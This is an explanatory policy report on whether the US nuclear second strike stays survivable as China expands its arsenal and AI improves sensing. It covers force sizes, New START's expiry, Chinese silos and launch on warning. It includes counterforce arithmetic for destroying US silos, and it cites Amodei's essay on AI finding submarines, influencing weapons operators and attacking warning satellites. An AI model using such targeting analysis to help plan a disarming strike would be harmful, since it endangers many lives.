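# China's Nuclear Expansion, AI Sensing and the Survivability of the US Nuclear Deterrent

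## How a second strike deters, and what the United States would retaliate with

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States has relied on it since the early Cold War, and its current guidance calls for deterring Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. The threat holds only if enough US weapons would still be usable after an enemy attacked them. Some writers ask whether this will stay true against China, because China is greatly expanding its nuclear arsenal, though it is still far smaller than the American one, and because artificial intelligence (AI) could make it easier to find weapons that depend on staying hidden. The most important of those weapons are the submarines that carry most of the deployed US warheads.

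### The second strike

A country can deter an attack by convincing an opponent that it would probably fail, or that the punishment would outweigh the gain. Nuclear deterrence depends almost entirely on the threat of punishment, since no country can reliably protect its cities from a large missile attack. Strategists call this punishment a *second strike*, meaning nuclear retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack (the *first strike*).

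A first strike on cities would leave the victim's missiles intact, and the victim could use them to destroy the attacker's cities. An attacker who hopes to escape such retaliation therefore has to target the victim's weapons, which is called *counterforce*. A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return is a *disarming strike*. *Survivability* is the ability of nuclear forces to retaliate after an attack.

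Deterrence depends less on the size of an arsenal than on how much of it would survive a first strike. If an attacker destroyed 95 percent of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 could wreck 50 cities. If the country had only 100 warheads, five would remain. Whether five are enough to deter depends on what the attacker wants and what its leaders could bear to lose, and there is no agreed threshold for "unacceptable" losses. But a government would need an extraordinary reason to start a war in which it expected to lose five cities. It would also have to be sure it could destroy 95 percent of the warheads, in an operation that nobody has ever tried.

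Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, discussed the effects of a secure second strike in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy argued that once both sides have one, disputes depend less on which side is stronger and more on which side cares more and will run the higher risk of nuclear war. For example, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington can push Moscow only so far on matters that Moscow considers vital. Below that limit, Washington can still apply a good deal of pressure, and even war remains possible.

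A country whose missiles are in places the enemy knows can also *launch on warning*, firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands, so that the enemy's warheads hit empty silos. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. The president would have only part of that time to decide, based on satellite and radar reports, and could not call the missiles back if the reports turned out to be false. A force that can survive an attack and fire afterwards spares the president that decision, which is a large part of the case for submarines.

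### Three ways to stop retaliation

Lalwani distinguished three ways in which a state could take away a rival's second strike:

- It could destroy the weapons, all of them, in what strategists call a splendid first strike. For that it would have to know where every silo, submarine and mobile launcher was at the same moment.
- It could stop the order to fire by disabling nuclear command and control, meaning the warning sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order nuclear use.
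- It could intercept the missiles after launch, with defences good enough that the rival's threat no longer frightened anyone.

An attacker could combine a strike on the warheads with attacks on communications and missile defences. If the strike destroyed 90 percent of 1,000 warheads, broken communications kept half of the remaining 100 from being launched, and defences stopped half of the rest, 25 would get through. These figures are optimistic for the attacker, and they assume that the victim waits until after the strike to retaliate. If the victim launches on warning instead, the strike hits empty silos and the defences face hundreds of warheads rather than 50.

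A second strike also limits what a country can gain from an *AI lead*, which here means a margin in AI capability large enough to change what the country can design, build or detect before its rival can respond. Such a lead could bring a richer economy, better conventional weapons and better hacking. None of that lets the leader dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival, because a rival facing conquest can still destroy the leader's cities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who doubt that AI will overturn deterrence, argue that the advantages of AI have a limit while deterrence lasts, but that if AI undermines deterrence, the leading state could coerce its adversaries as no state can now. China could therefore use an AI lead to dominate the United States only if it could also prevent US retaliation.

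In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asks what a government with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could do to governments without one. He uses the phrase to mean millions of copies of an AI system more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields. Amodei is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against such a government. He writes that powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or mount a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, partly because China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

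Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. He names possibilities without explaining how an AI system would find a submarine. Finding the submarines would threaten the forces that US retaliation most depends on. Blinding the warning satellites would matter much less. It would rule out launch on warning and so expose the silo missiles, but a submarine at sea can wait for its order until after the attack.

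Another possibility in the essay is that a country might fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. Nuclear weapons have never been much use against that kind of defeat. So although a second strike that survives is necessary for holding off a rival with better AI, it may not be sufficient.

### The US force in 2026

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, with about 1,770 deployed and 1,930 in storage. About 100 of the deployed weapons are tactical bombs at European air bases, which have no obvious role in a war with China. The other deployed weapons belong to the "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The table gives the paper's estimates for each force.

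| Force | Launchers | Warheads deployed | Warheads assigned, including reserves | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 missiles, 450 silos | 400 | up to 800 | Hardened silos, large numbers, launch on warning |
| Missile submarines | 14 boats, up to 20 missiles each | about 970 | up to 1,920 | Concealment at sea |
| Bombers | about 60 with nuclear missions | about 300 | about 805 | Take-off and dispersal |

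The silo missile is the Minuteman III, which the Air Force first deployed in 1970. Its silos lie in three large fields in Montana, North Dakota, and the area where Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado meet. Fifty of the 450 silos are empty but ready to take a missile. Each missile carries one warhead of 300 or 335 kilotons, about twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The silos do not move and their positions are public, so better sensing puts them in almost no additional danger. They are useful partly because an enemy would have to use many warheads to attack them. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) describes this role with the common but unflattering term "nuclear sponge".

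Silo missiles fired at China would have to fly over Russia, and Kristensen and colleagues think it unlikely that even the longer-range missile now in development could avoid this. A president who answered a Chinese attack from the silos would have to hope that Moscow understood the missiles were headed for China.

The United States would therefore retaliate mainly with its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), which are nuclear-powered and carry long-range nuclear missiles. The Navy has 14 Ohio-class SSBNs, eight based near Bangor in Washington State and six at Kings Bay in Georgia. Their Trident II missiles have a range of more than 12,000 kilometres, so each boat has a very large area of ocean to hide in. Patrols last 77 days on average, and more than 60 percent of them now take place in the Pacific.

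Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe, who directs the Navy's missile programme, told Congress in April 2026 that Ohio-class submarines carry about 70 percent of deployed US warheads (Wolfe (2026), in *Statement of Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe*). That share fits arms-control counting, which credits each bomber with one warhead. Counting the weapons stored at bomber bases instead puts the submarines' share of the strategic total nearer 58 percent.

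The number of submarines at sea matters more than the size of the fleet. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that eight to ten are usually at sea. Four or five of these are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and the others could reach full alert within hours or days. Each boat carries about 90 warheads on average, so those at sea carry roughly 720 to 900 in total, including 360 to 450 on the boats on hard alert. A surprise attack on the two bases would probably destroy the four to six boats in port. In a crisis, the Navy could send more of them to sea.

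Winter-Levy refers to as many as 200 warheads on one submarine, about twice what a boat carries now. That figure is close to what a boat could carry with all 24 of its original missile tubes in use and eight warheads on every missile. The argument still holds, because a single boat that escaped would have some 90 warheads, nearly all with yields of 90 or 455 kilotons.

The bombers are the most vulnerable of the three forces on an ordinary day. The Air Force has 19 B-2s and 76 B-52s, and 46 of the B-52s are equipped for nuclear weapons. It assigns about 60 aircraft in all to nuclear missions. Their weapons are normally kept in storage at two bases, Minot in North Dakota and Whiteman in Missouri, so an attack without warning could destroy most of this force with a few warheads. With some days' notice, crews can load the aircraft. The Air Force has also practised spreading its bombers across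 many smaller airfields, some of them in Canada, so that an enemy would have to hit more places. Kristensen and colleagues note that an opponent might still defeat this if it had enough long-range weapons or could find the aircraft before they took off.

The United States has no mobile missiles on land. Russia and China both put missiles on large trucks that can drive off and hide, but Winter-Levy says the American public would not accept nuclear weapons on the highways. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended that the government consider road-mobile missiles. If AI makes it easier to track trucks from space, that would hurt China and Russia rather than the United States, which relies on submarines to hide its missiles.

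### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. China was never a party. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without any such limit for the first time since 1972 (Knox 2026, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*). In September 2025, President Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied, and that Moscow then announced it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

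The US force had changed little by the spring. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department under secretary, said that the country had non-deployed nuclear capacity which it could use "if directed by the president". Liang, writing in March, reported no such direction. The Air Force is prepared to put several warheads on each Minuteman III and to make every B-52 nuclear-capable, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. TRT World mentions another option, reopening the submarine missile tubes that the Navy disabled to comply with the treaty, four on each boat and 56 in all. A Minuteman III flew with two warheads in a test on 3 March, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, but the Air Force had occasionally flown such tests while the treaty was in force.

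Knox expects that if a president did give the order, each country could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double its deployed force within a few years. The table above is consistent with the US half of that estimate, since loading every assigned warhead would raise the US strategic total from about 1,670 to about 3,525.

How much those warheads would add to a second strike depends on where they are deployed. A strike that destroys a silo also destroys all the warheads in it, and putting two or three in one silo makes it a more valuable target. Extra weapons at a bomber base would be no safer than the ones already there. The added warheads would increase the surviving force much only if they were on submarines at sea, where the United States already has several hundred.

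### Sentinel and Columbia

The Air Force intends to replace the Minuteman III with a new silo-based missile, the Sentinel. Planners had assumed they could reuse the existing silos and copper cables, but they now have to rebuild the silos and lay more than 7,500 miles of fibre-optic line. By 2024 the projected cost had reached $141 billion. Kristensen and colleagues report that the first test flight should take place before March 2028 and that the first missiles may not be operational until fiscal year 2033.

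The delay is expensive, but it does little harm to deterrence. The office that runs the Minuteman III has concluded that the missile could stay in service until 2050, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, expressed "full faith and confidence" in sustaining it (Exchange Monitor's *Correll confident in ‘graceful transition’ from Minuteman III to Sentinel*). In 2020 the Air Force estimated that a three-year delay could take about 85 missiles off alert. At one warhead each, those missiles carry about 5 percent of the warheads in the deployed strategic force, and they belong to its most exposed part.

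A gap in the submarine force would be more serious. The Ohio boats were built to last 30 years but will have to serve for 42, and the oldest are due to retire from 2027. At least 12 boats of the new Columbia class are to replace them. Early in 2026 the lead boat was running 17 months late, with delivery possible only in March 2029. By November the shipyards had more than doubled their rate of work, and Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reported that delivery was again expected in 2028. The Navy plans to start loading missiles on the class in fiscal year 2030. A first patrol in 2031 may be optimistic, since Kristensen and colleagues expect three years of sea trials after delivery.

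Money is not the obstacle to building more Columbia submarines. In July the Navy awarded $76.6 billion for five of them and nine attack submarines (Ceder 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). An official told Congress in April that the Navy might buy three Columbias beyond the planned 12 (Arms Control Association, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*).

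In the meantime the Navy is preparing to keep up to five Ohio boats in service for three or four extra years. If it extends only one, the operational fleet will fall below 12 for about three years. Even then, the fleet would have enough firepower. Each Columbia has 16 missile tubes, so 12 boats could carry 192 missiles and, at eight warheads per missile, more than 1,500 warheads, well above the 970 now deployed at sea. The number of boats is a bigger concern, because an enemy trying to find every submarine would have fewer to find. However, the new boats will be significantly quieter than the old ones, because an electric motor replaces the noisy mechanical gears, and their reactors will never need the long refuelling overhaul that used to keep Ohio boats in the yard.

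## The size, readiness and purpose of China's nuclear buildup

China is enlarging its nuclear arsenal, while the United States is replacing old weapons with roughly as many new ones. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 620 warheads, a sixth of the US stockpile. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts it at about 290 in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. China has never published a figure, so outside researchers rely on satellite photographs, military parades, Chinese military writing and statements by US officials, and some of their findings are much better supported than others.

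### What China has built

The silos are the best-documented part of the buildup, because anyone can buy satellite images of them. Since March 2020 China has been building three large silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart, too far for one warhead to destroy two. US conventional cruise missiles cannot reach any of the fields. All 320 silos are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire at short notice. China is also building 30 silos in its central and eastern mountains for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuel missile, which will bring the DF-5 total to 48. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the US land-based missile force.

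The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and colleagues for each part of the arsenal. The submarine figure assumes one warhead per missile.

| Force | Launchers | Warheads | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, in silos and on trucks | 475 | just over 400 | Continental United States |
| DF-26 missiles, on trucks | about 300 | about 100 | Guam and US bases in Northeast Asia |
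| Missile submarines | 6 boats, 12 missiles each | 72 | Northwestern United States, from China's northern waters |
| H-6N bombers | about 20 | up to 20 | Targets in the region |

China has more intercontinental launchers than missiles to put in them. Of its 475 launchers, a little over 300 may have missiles. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), gives higher figures of 550 launchers and 400 missiles. At least 100 of the launchers are trucks that can disperse and hide in tunnels.

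The DF-26 force has grown fastest, from 18 launchers in 2018 to about 300, but most of them probably have conventional missions. The bombers matter least to the United States. Only one bomber brigade is known to have a nuclear mission, and in February 2026 the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command called China "a regional bomber force at best".

China's six missile submarines have their main base on Hainan Island, in the South China Sea. The Pentagon believes that they now carry the JL-3, a missile with a range of about 10,000 kilometres. The missile could not reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, but it could reach the northwestern states from the Bohai Sea, east of Beijing. Erickson (2025), in *World’s Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up*, describes a Pentagon map on which the JL-3's range covers Washington, DC, and most of the country. Kristensen and colleagues,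 however, estimate that a submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan to hit Washington, DC.

These boats are also loud. One estimate found the first of the class to be about a hundred times noisier than the quietest US and Russian missile submarines, although later boats are probably quieter. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", meaning that at least one boat is usually at sea. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed the entire fleet in port, with four boats at Hainan and two in a shipyard. The United States usually has eight to ten missile submarines at sea. A quieter Chinese class, the Type 096, is behind schedule, and the shipyard is still building the older design.

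### How many silos hold missiles

The Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of the desert silos. Matt Korda, who monitors the fields for the Federation of American Scientists, had not found enough evidence in commercial images to confirm this (Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). He suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications. A later search of images from several companies' satellites also found no widespread loading, but crews could have loaded missiles between satellite passes. In the spring of 2024, temporary covers hid more than 30 silos at Yumen, but they were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them and probably sheltered repairs.

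The estimate of 620 warheads depends partly on this unconfirmed loading. Kristensen and colleagues cannot get above 600, the figure the Pentagon gives, without assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The forces they can observe would otherwise account for only about 460. Their total is therefore not an independent check on the Pentagon's. They think China has probably made warheads in advance for missiles it has yet to field.

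### The forecasts and the plutonium

In 2020 the Pentagon counted just over 200 Chinese warheads and expected the number to double within a decade, but it doubled in about two years. The Pentagon then predicted 1,000 warheads by 2030 and, in its 2022 report, about 1,500 by 2035. It has not repeated the 2035 figure since. The December 2025 edition, the latest as of the start of December 2026, put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and said that production had slowed, but still forecast more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

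For that forecast to come true, production would now have to speed up again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China went from 600 warheads to 620 in the year to January 2026 (Choi (2026), in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). At that rate, it would have about 700 at the start of 2030. To reach 1,000 by then, it would have to add 95 a year, close to the pace of the early 2020s. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. They consider the result feasible, but it depends on how many silos China fills and how many warheads it puts on each missile. If China put a single-warhead missile in every desert silo, its intercontinental force would rise from just over 400 warheads to about 600.

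US intelligence has both overestimated and underestimated the growth of China's arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's count for that year. The forecast made in 2020 then proved far too low. Straight-line projections have been unreliable for a programme that depends on political decisions in Beijing.

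China's supply of plutonium will eventually limit the growth of its arsenal, though probably not before 2030. China stopped making plutonium for weapons decades ago. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Kristensen and colleagues judge that this stockpile could support about 1,000 warheads, which works out at about 2.9 kilograms of plutonium each. To build a much larger arsenal, China would need to produce more plutonium.

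The most likely source is a pair of fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province. By some estimates, they could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 110 more warheads at the same rate. China says the reactors are for civilian power, and some experts consider such reactors an inefficient way to make weapon material. The first was due to come online in 2023, but the Department of Defense thought it was still undergoing tests in early 2025. Based on recent satellite images, Korda thinks it may now be operating. Zhang thinks fissile material limits the buildup less than people often assume.

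### The argument that the estimates are too low

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, believes the US government is badly underestimating China. He says the reported slowdown makes no sense while China is adding launchers and rebuilding the plants that make warhead components (Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). He notes that a year earlier the Federation of American Scientists estimated that China had only about 30 armed silos, so if the number is now above 100, there should be at least 70 more warheads. He also cites General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous US estimate.

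The silos do not prove his point, because China could have filled them during a year of slow warhead production by drawing on warheads it stockpiled before the silos were ready. His evidence from the component plants is better. Korda also describes China expanding its capacity to make warhead parts, which could mean that it is upgrading old warheads, preparing to build more, or both.

Schneider also argues that the silo missile may carry several warheads, so the silos could add many times more warheads than the official count implies. General Cotton said in 2023 that a missile of this family could carry more than one. But US Air Force intelligence assessed in 2020 that the same missile carried a single warhead, and extra warheads would shorten its range. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that China has a warhead small enough for the missile to carry several, although some claim it has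 developed one.

The highest forecast that Schneider cites, by the analyst Richard Fisher, is 6,328 to 8,260 Chinese warheads by 2035. That is hard to reconcile with China's likely plutonium supply. Even if both reactors had begun producing 330 kilograms a year in January 2026, China would have a little over six tonnes by the end of 2035, enough for about 2,100 warheads at 2.9 kilograms each. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official whom Schneider also cites, thinks that designs using more enriched uranium could multiply the number of warheads "by a factor of two or more". Doubling it gives 4,200, which is more than the US stockpile but well short of Fisher's range. Reaching even the bottom of that range would require tripling it. An arsenal somewhat above the official estimate is much more plausible.

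### Warheads in storage

Analysts think China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, in regional depots and a central store under the Qinling mountains. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, controls the release of the warheads. According to Choi, SIPRI estimates that about 34 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026, up from 24 a year before. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but this is unconfirmed.

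China described this arrangement in an official statement in April 2026. Its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, raise it if the country comes under nuclear threat, and strike back if an enemy attacks. The reasoning is that a nuclear attack would almost certainly follow weeks of tension, leaving time to fit the warheads, and that some launchers in mountain tunnels would survive any attack. Storage on this scale would also make a surprise attack on the United States harder, because China would first have to move hundreds of warheads to its missiles, and US intelligence would have a good chance of noticing.

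The move may become shorter, because warheads could be stored in underground installations at both of the larger silo fields, although no image has shown any there. At Yumen, crews were still tunnelling in March 2026 beside what looks like the field's headquarters.

### The move toward launch on warning

China traditionally held that a country able to retaliate after an attack has no need to fire before the enemy's warheads land. Several pieces of evidence suggest that it now wants the option to fire first on warning of an attack. The Pentagon believes that China had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, including two launched in the previous year or so. It says their infrared sensors can reportedly spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then confirm the attack. An intercontinental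 missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so Chinese leaders would have perhaps 25 minutes to check the warning, decide whether to fire and get their missiles out of the silos, and less if the attack came from a nearby submarine.

China has also practised parts of a launch on warning. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a real one. In a 2021 exercise, umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. The Chinese account did not say whether the unit had nuclear weapons.

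Chinese military writing also suggests a move toward launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) quotes a 2013 textbook from the army's Academy of Military Science, which says that China could fire once it had confirmed that enemy missiles were on their way. The 2020 edition dropped that passage but called for high alert and rapid response. Cheng concludes that China is probably adopting launch on warning, but that it is unclear how many silos will take part or how much proof of an attack leaders would demand.

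Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. The same satellites and exercises would help a country that only wanted to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, whether before or after an attack. Keeping warheads in storage is another reason for doubt, since a missile must already carry its warhead to be useful for launch on warning. China must either keep some silos armed in peacetime, which would be a large change, or intend to use the system in crises after it has taken the warheads out of storage.

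To keep silos armed, Xi would also have to trust the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, but he has spent three years purging it. In July 2023 he replaced its commander and its political commissar on the same day with officers from the navy and the air force. The new commander, Wang Houbin, has since been purged too. Erickson recounts that at least eight Rocket Force generals lost their positions in a little over a year, and that investigators detained at least five defense-industry leaders, including the head of the largest missile manufacturer. According to the Department of Defense, eight of the 42 military members of the party's Central Committee chosen in 2022 had been removed or were under investigation.

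Some of the corruption affected the weapons. US intelligence found that some silo lids would not open properly, which may explain the repairs at Yumen. The purges might eventually produce a better force, and fixing the lids has presumably helped already. But Kristensen and colleagues think Xi is unlikely to give these officers warheads in normal times. Launch on warning would require him to leave them in charge of armed missiles every day. The danger of a false alarm gives him another reason to hesitate.

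### The promise not to strike first

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the pledge in November 2025. A disarming strike on the United States would be the most extreme breach of that pledge, so anyone who fully trusted the pledge could rule out such a strike.

There is some reason to take China's no-first-use pledge seriously. In the Rocket Force's launch exercises, an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and crews train under simulated radioactive contamination. Opponents of the pledge publish their arguments in China, but they appear to be a minority. Cheng looked for five signs that China was abandoning the pledge and found two, more warheads on missiles and higher alert. Both could also be meant to speed up retaliation. Cheng did not find the other three: exercises that begin with a Chinese first strike, official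 silence about the pledge, and growing calls to drop it.

The exceptions to China's no-first-use pledge are vaguer. A 2004 Chinese military text discusses "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence" if an enemy used conventional weapons against nuclear plants or major cities, though it seems to mean threatening to use nuclear weapons, not using them. Chinese officials have said privately that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on their nuclear forces. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan endangered the Communist Party's rule. The 2013 textbook says that launch on warning would be compatible with the pledge, but Fu Cong, formerly China's senior arms-control diplomat, has said that it would not.

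One Chinese argument for keeping the no-first-use pledge is purely practical. Song Minghang, a master's student whose thesis Cheng discusses, analysed a Chinese first strike on the United States and concluded that missile defences would stop all but a few of the weapons. This argument would weaken as the arsenal grew. Because China could abandon the pledge quickly, it is better evidence of what China plans now than of what it would do if it gained the means to disarm the United States.

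### Why China is building

Cunningham (2023) wrote in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* that "policymakers and scholars outside of China do not know", and Beijing has explained very little since. It has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist.

Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that China wants to be sure it can retaliate, and that its leaders have always built their forces against whichever country they saw as the main enemy. The 1965 missile plan covered both superpowers, with one type for Soviet cities and US bases in Japan, another for Guam and Moscow, and the largest for the continental United States. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China focused the programme on Soviet targets. It stopped building in the 1980s once it could retaliate against Soviet cities, even though it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United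 States, by then a quasi-ally. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary again, and they decided how large the new force would be during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

On this account, the old arsenal looked too small because the United States was getting better at finding Chinese missiles before launch and intercepting them afterwards. If a US strike destroyed 90 percent of 100 Chinese missiles, American defences would have some hope of stopping the remaining ten. At the same rate, 40 out of 400 missiles would survive. Silos do not depend on being hidden from US satellites. An attacker would need at least 320 warheads to destroy the desert silos, and if China could launch on warning, many of those warheads might hit empty silos. Zhang expects the final size of the arsenal to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons Washington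 builds.

This explains the silos well, but it explains less well why China has fielded so many DF-26s, or why it is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, which would do little to help it retaliate against American cities. These weapons fit better with the idea that China wants political leverage, above all over Taiwan. In December 2012, less than three weeks after taking power, Xi told the generals in charge of the missile force that it was a "pillar of our status as a great power". He wanted plans for responding to intervention by "a powerful enemy", the usual phrase for the United States. Erickson, who recounts the speech, connects it to the goals Xi has set for 2027. One is "strategic counterbalance", which the Pentagon interprets as building a strong enough deterrent, including nuclear forces, to restrain the United States in a war over Taiwan.

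Lee and Lee (2025), in *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States*, go further and describe the buildup as a means of winning without fighting, by weakening an opponent's will and public support for war. Tong Zhao, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), asks whether China still seeks only nuclear stability, its traditional aim. These readings are largely compatible with Zhang's. If China is confident in its second strike, it can take more risks in a conventional war, whether or not its leaders ordered the silos for that purpose.

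Several senior US officials believe that China is aiming for parity, an arsenal equal to the American one. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. The case for this is strongest if one counts launchers, because China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States. China has never said how many warheads would be enough. Cheng also cites a US Air Force comparison of two editions of a Chinese military textbook, which found that the 2020 edition had removed earlier references to limits on the nuclear force.

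China is much further from parity in warheads. To match the US stockpile in five years, it would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, about six times its fastest recent pace. To match only the deployed US warheads in that time, it would have to add about 230 a year and take its entire arsenal out of storage. Even the abandoned forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 is less than half the current US total. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the present expansion will lead to parity, and Cheng thinks parity is probably not a goal. But David Logan and Phillip Saunders, American specialists whom Cheng cites, think China may eventually pursue parity if its leaders decide a great power needs an arsenal of that size.

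## What a larger Chinese arsenal could destroy in the United States

A larger arsenal would let China attack more targets in the United States, but only those whose positions it knows. It knows the positions of nearly all the targets on land. The Air Force has 450 silos, 50 of them empty, and 45 launch control centres. There are also two submarine bases and three bomber bases, at Barksdale in Louisiana, Minot and Whiteman. The locations of the main command posts, such as the Pentagon and Strategic Command's headquarters near Omaha, are also publicly known. The eight to ten submarines at sea are the only large part of the force whose positions are not publicly known.

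Of these targets, the bases offer by far the most destruction per warhead. About ten warheads, two for each base, could destroy the submarines in port, most of the bombers on an ordinary day, and probably many of the reserve warheads stored nearby. But this threat predates China's present silo construction. China has had intercontinental missiles in silos since the early 1980s, and it had 18 such silos before the construction began. Hundreds of new warheads add little to the danger facing five bases, so if China used them to attack US nuclear forces, it would have to aim nearly all of them at US missile silos.

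### The silo calculation

A missile silo is a buried concrete and steel tube that only a very close nuclear explosion can destroy. The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys it is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion wrecks the silo. CEP, or "circular error probable", is the usual measure of accuracy. It is the radius of the circle around the aim point inside which half the warheads land. The formula assumes that misses scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction. The chance of landing outside the lethal radius is 0.5^((R/CEP)²), which is one half when R equals the CEP and one sixteenth when R is twice the CEP. Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP therefore helps an attacker as much as making the warhead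 eight times more powerful.

The values in this example are invented, because China does not publish the accuracy of its missiles. Suppose the lethal radius, R, is 1.5 times the CEP (for example, 300 metres and 200 metres). A warhead that arrives and explodes then has a 79 percent chance of destroying its silo. If only 85 percent of warheads work, the chance falls to 67 percent. Two warheads aimed at the same silo would both fail about 11 percent of the time (0.33 × 0.33), so 800 warheads fired at 400 silos would leave about 43 missiles.

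Even with perfect accuracy, a Chinese attack with two warheads per silo would leave nine missiles, because 15 percent of the warheads would not work. If only 70 percent worked, which is conceivable given the faulty silo lids recently found in China's missile force, 80 missiles would survive at the original accuracy. The calculation treats the two warheads as independent, but the first explosion could wreck the second warhead as it arrived, and a guidance flaw could make whole batches miss in the same direction.

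The table shows what happens as China adds warheads of the same accuracy and reliability. It includes eight US submarines at sea with 90 warheads each.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silo missiles left | US warheads left, including those at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 131 | 851 |
| 2 | 800 | 43 | 763 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 14 | 734 |
| 6 | 2,400 | fewer than 1 | about 720 |

Tripling the attack from 800 to 2,400 warheads reduces the number of surviving US warheads by about 6 percent.

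China's present stockpile of about 620 warheads is too small even for the 800-warhead attack on the silos. If China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, as the Pentagon forecasts, and still kept about 190 for its regional missiles, submarines and bombers, about 810 would be left for the intercontinental force, and the silo attack would use nearly all of them. Aiming two warheads at each of the 50 empty silos, 45 launch control centres and five bases as well would raise the number needed to 1,000.

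China would also need enough missiles to carry the warheads. If all 475 of its intercontinental launchers were loaded, each missile would have to carry an average of 1.7 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that China has probably not put multiple warheads on the missiles in its three new silo fields, and has deployed fewer multiple-warhead missiles than it could have. Putting multiple warheads on more of its missiles would be one of the clearer signs that China was preparing for counterforce.

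The attack would also use 800 Chinese warheads to destroy only about 357 American ones, because each Minuteman III carries one. If the United States loaded all 800 warheads assigned to its silo force, an average of two per missile, the same attack would destroy about 714. Kristensen and Korda point out that a single missile with multiple warheads can threaten up to ten silos. When both sides have such missiles, a first strike is therefore more tempting, and leaders are under pressure to fire before they lose their own.

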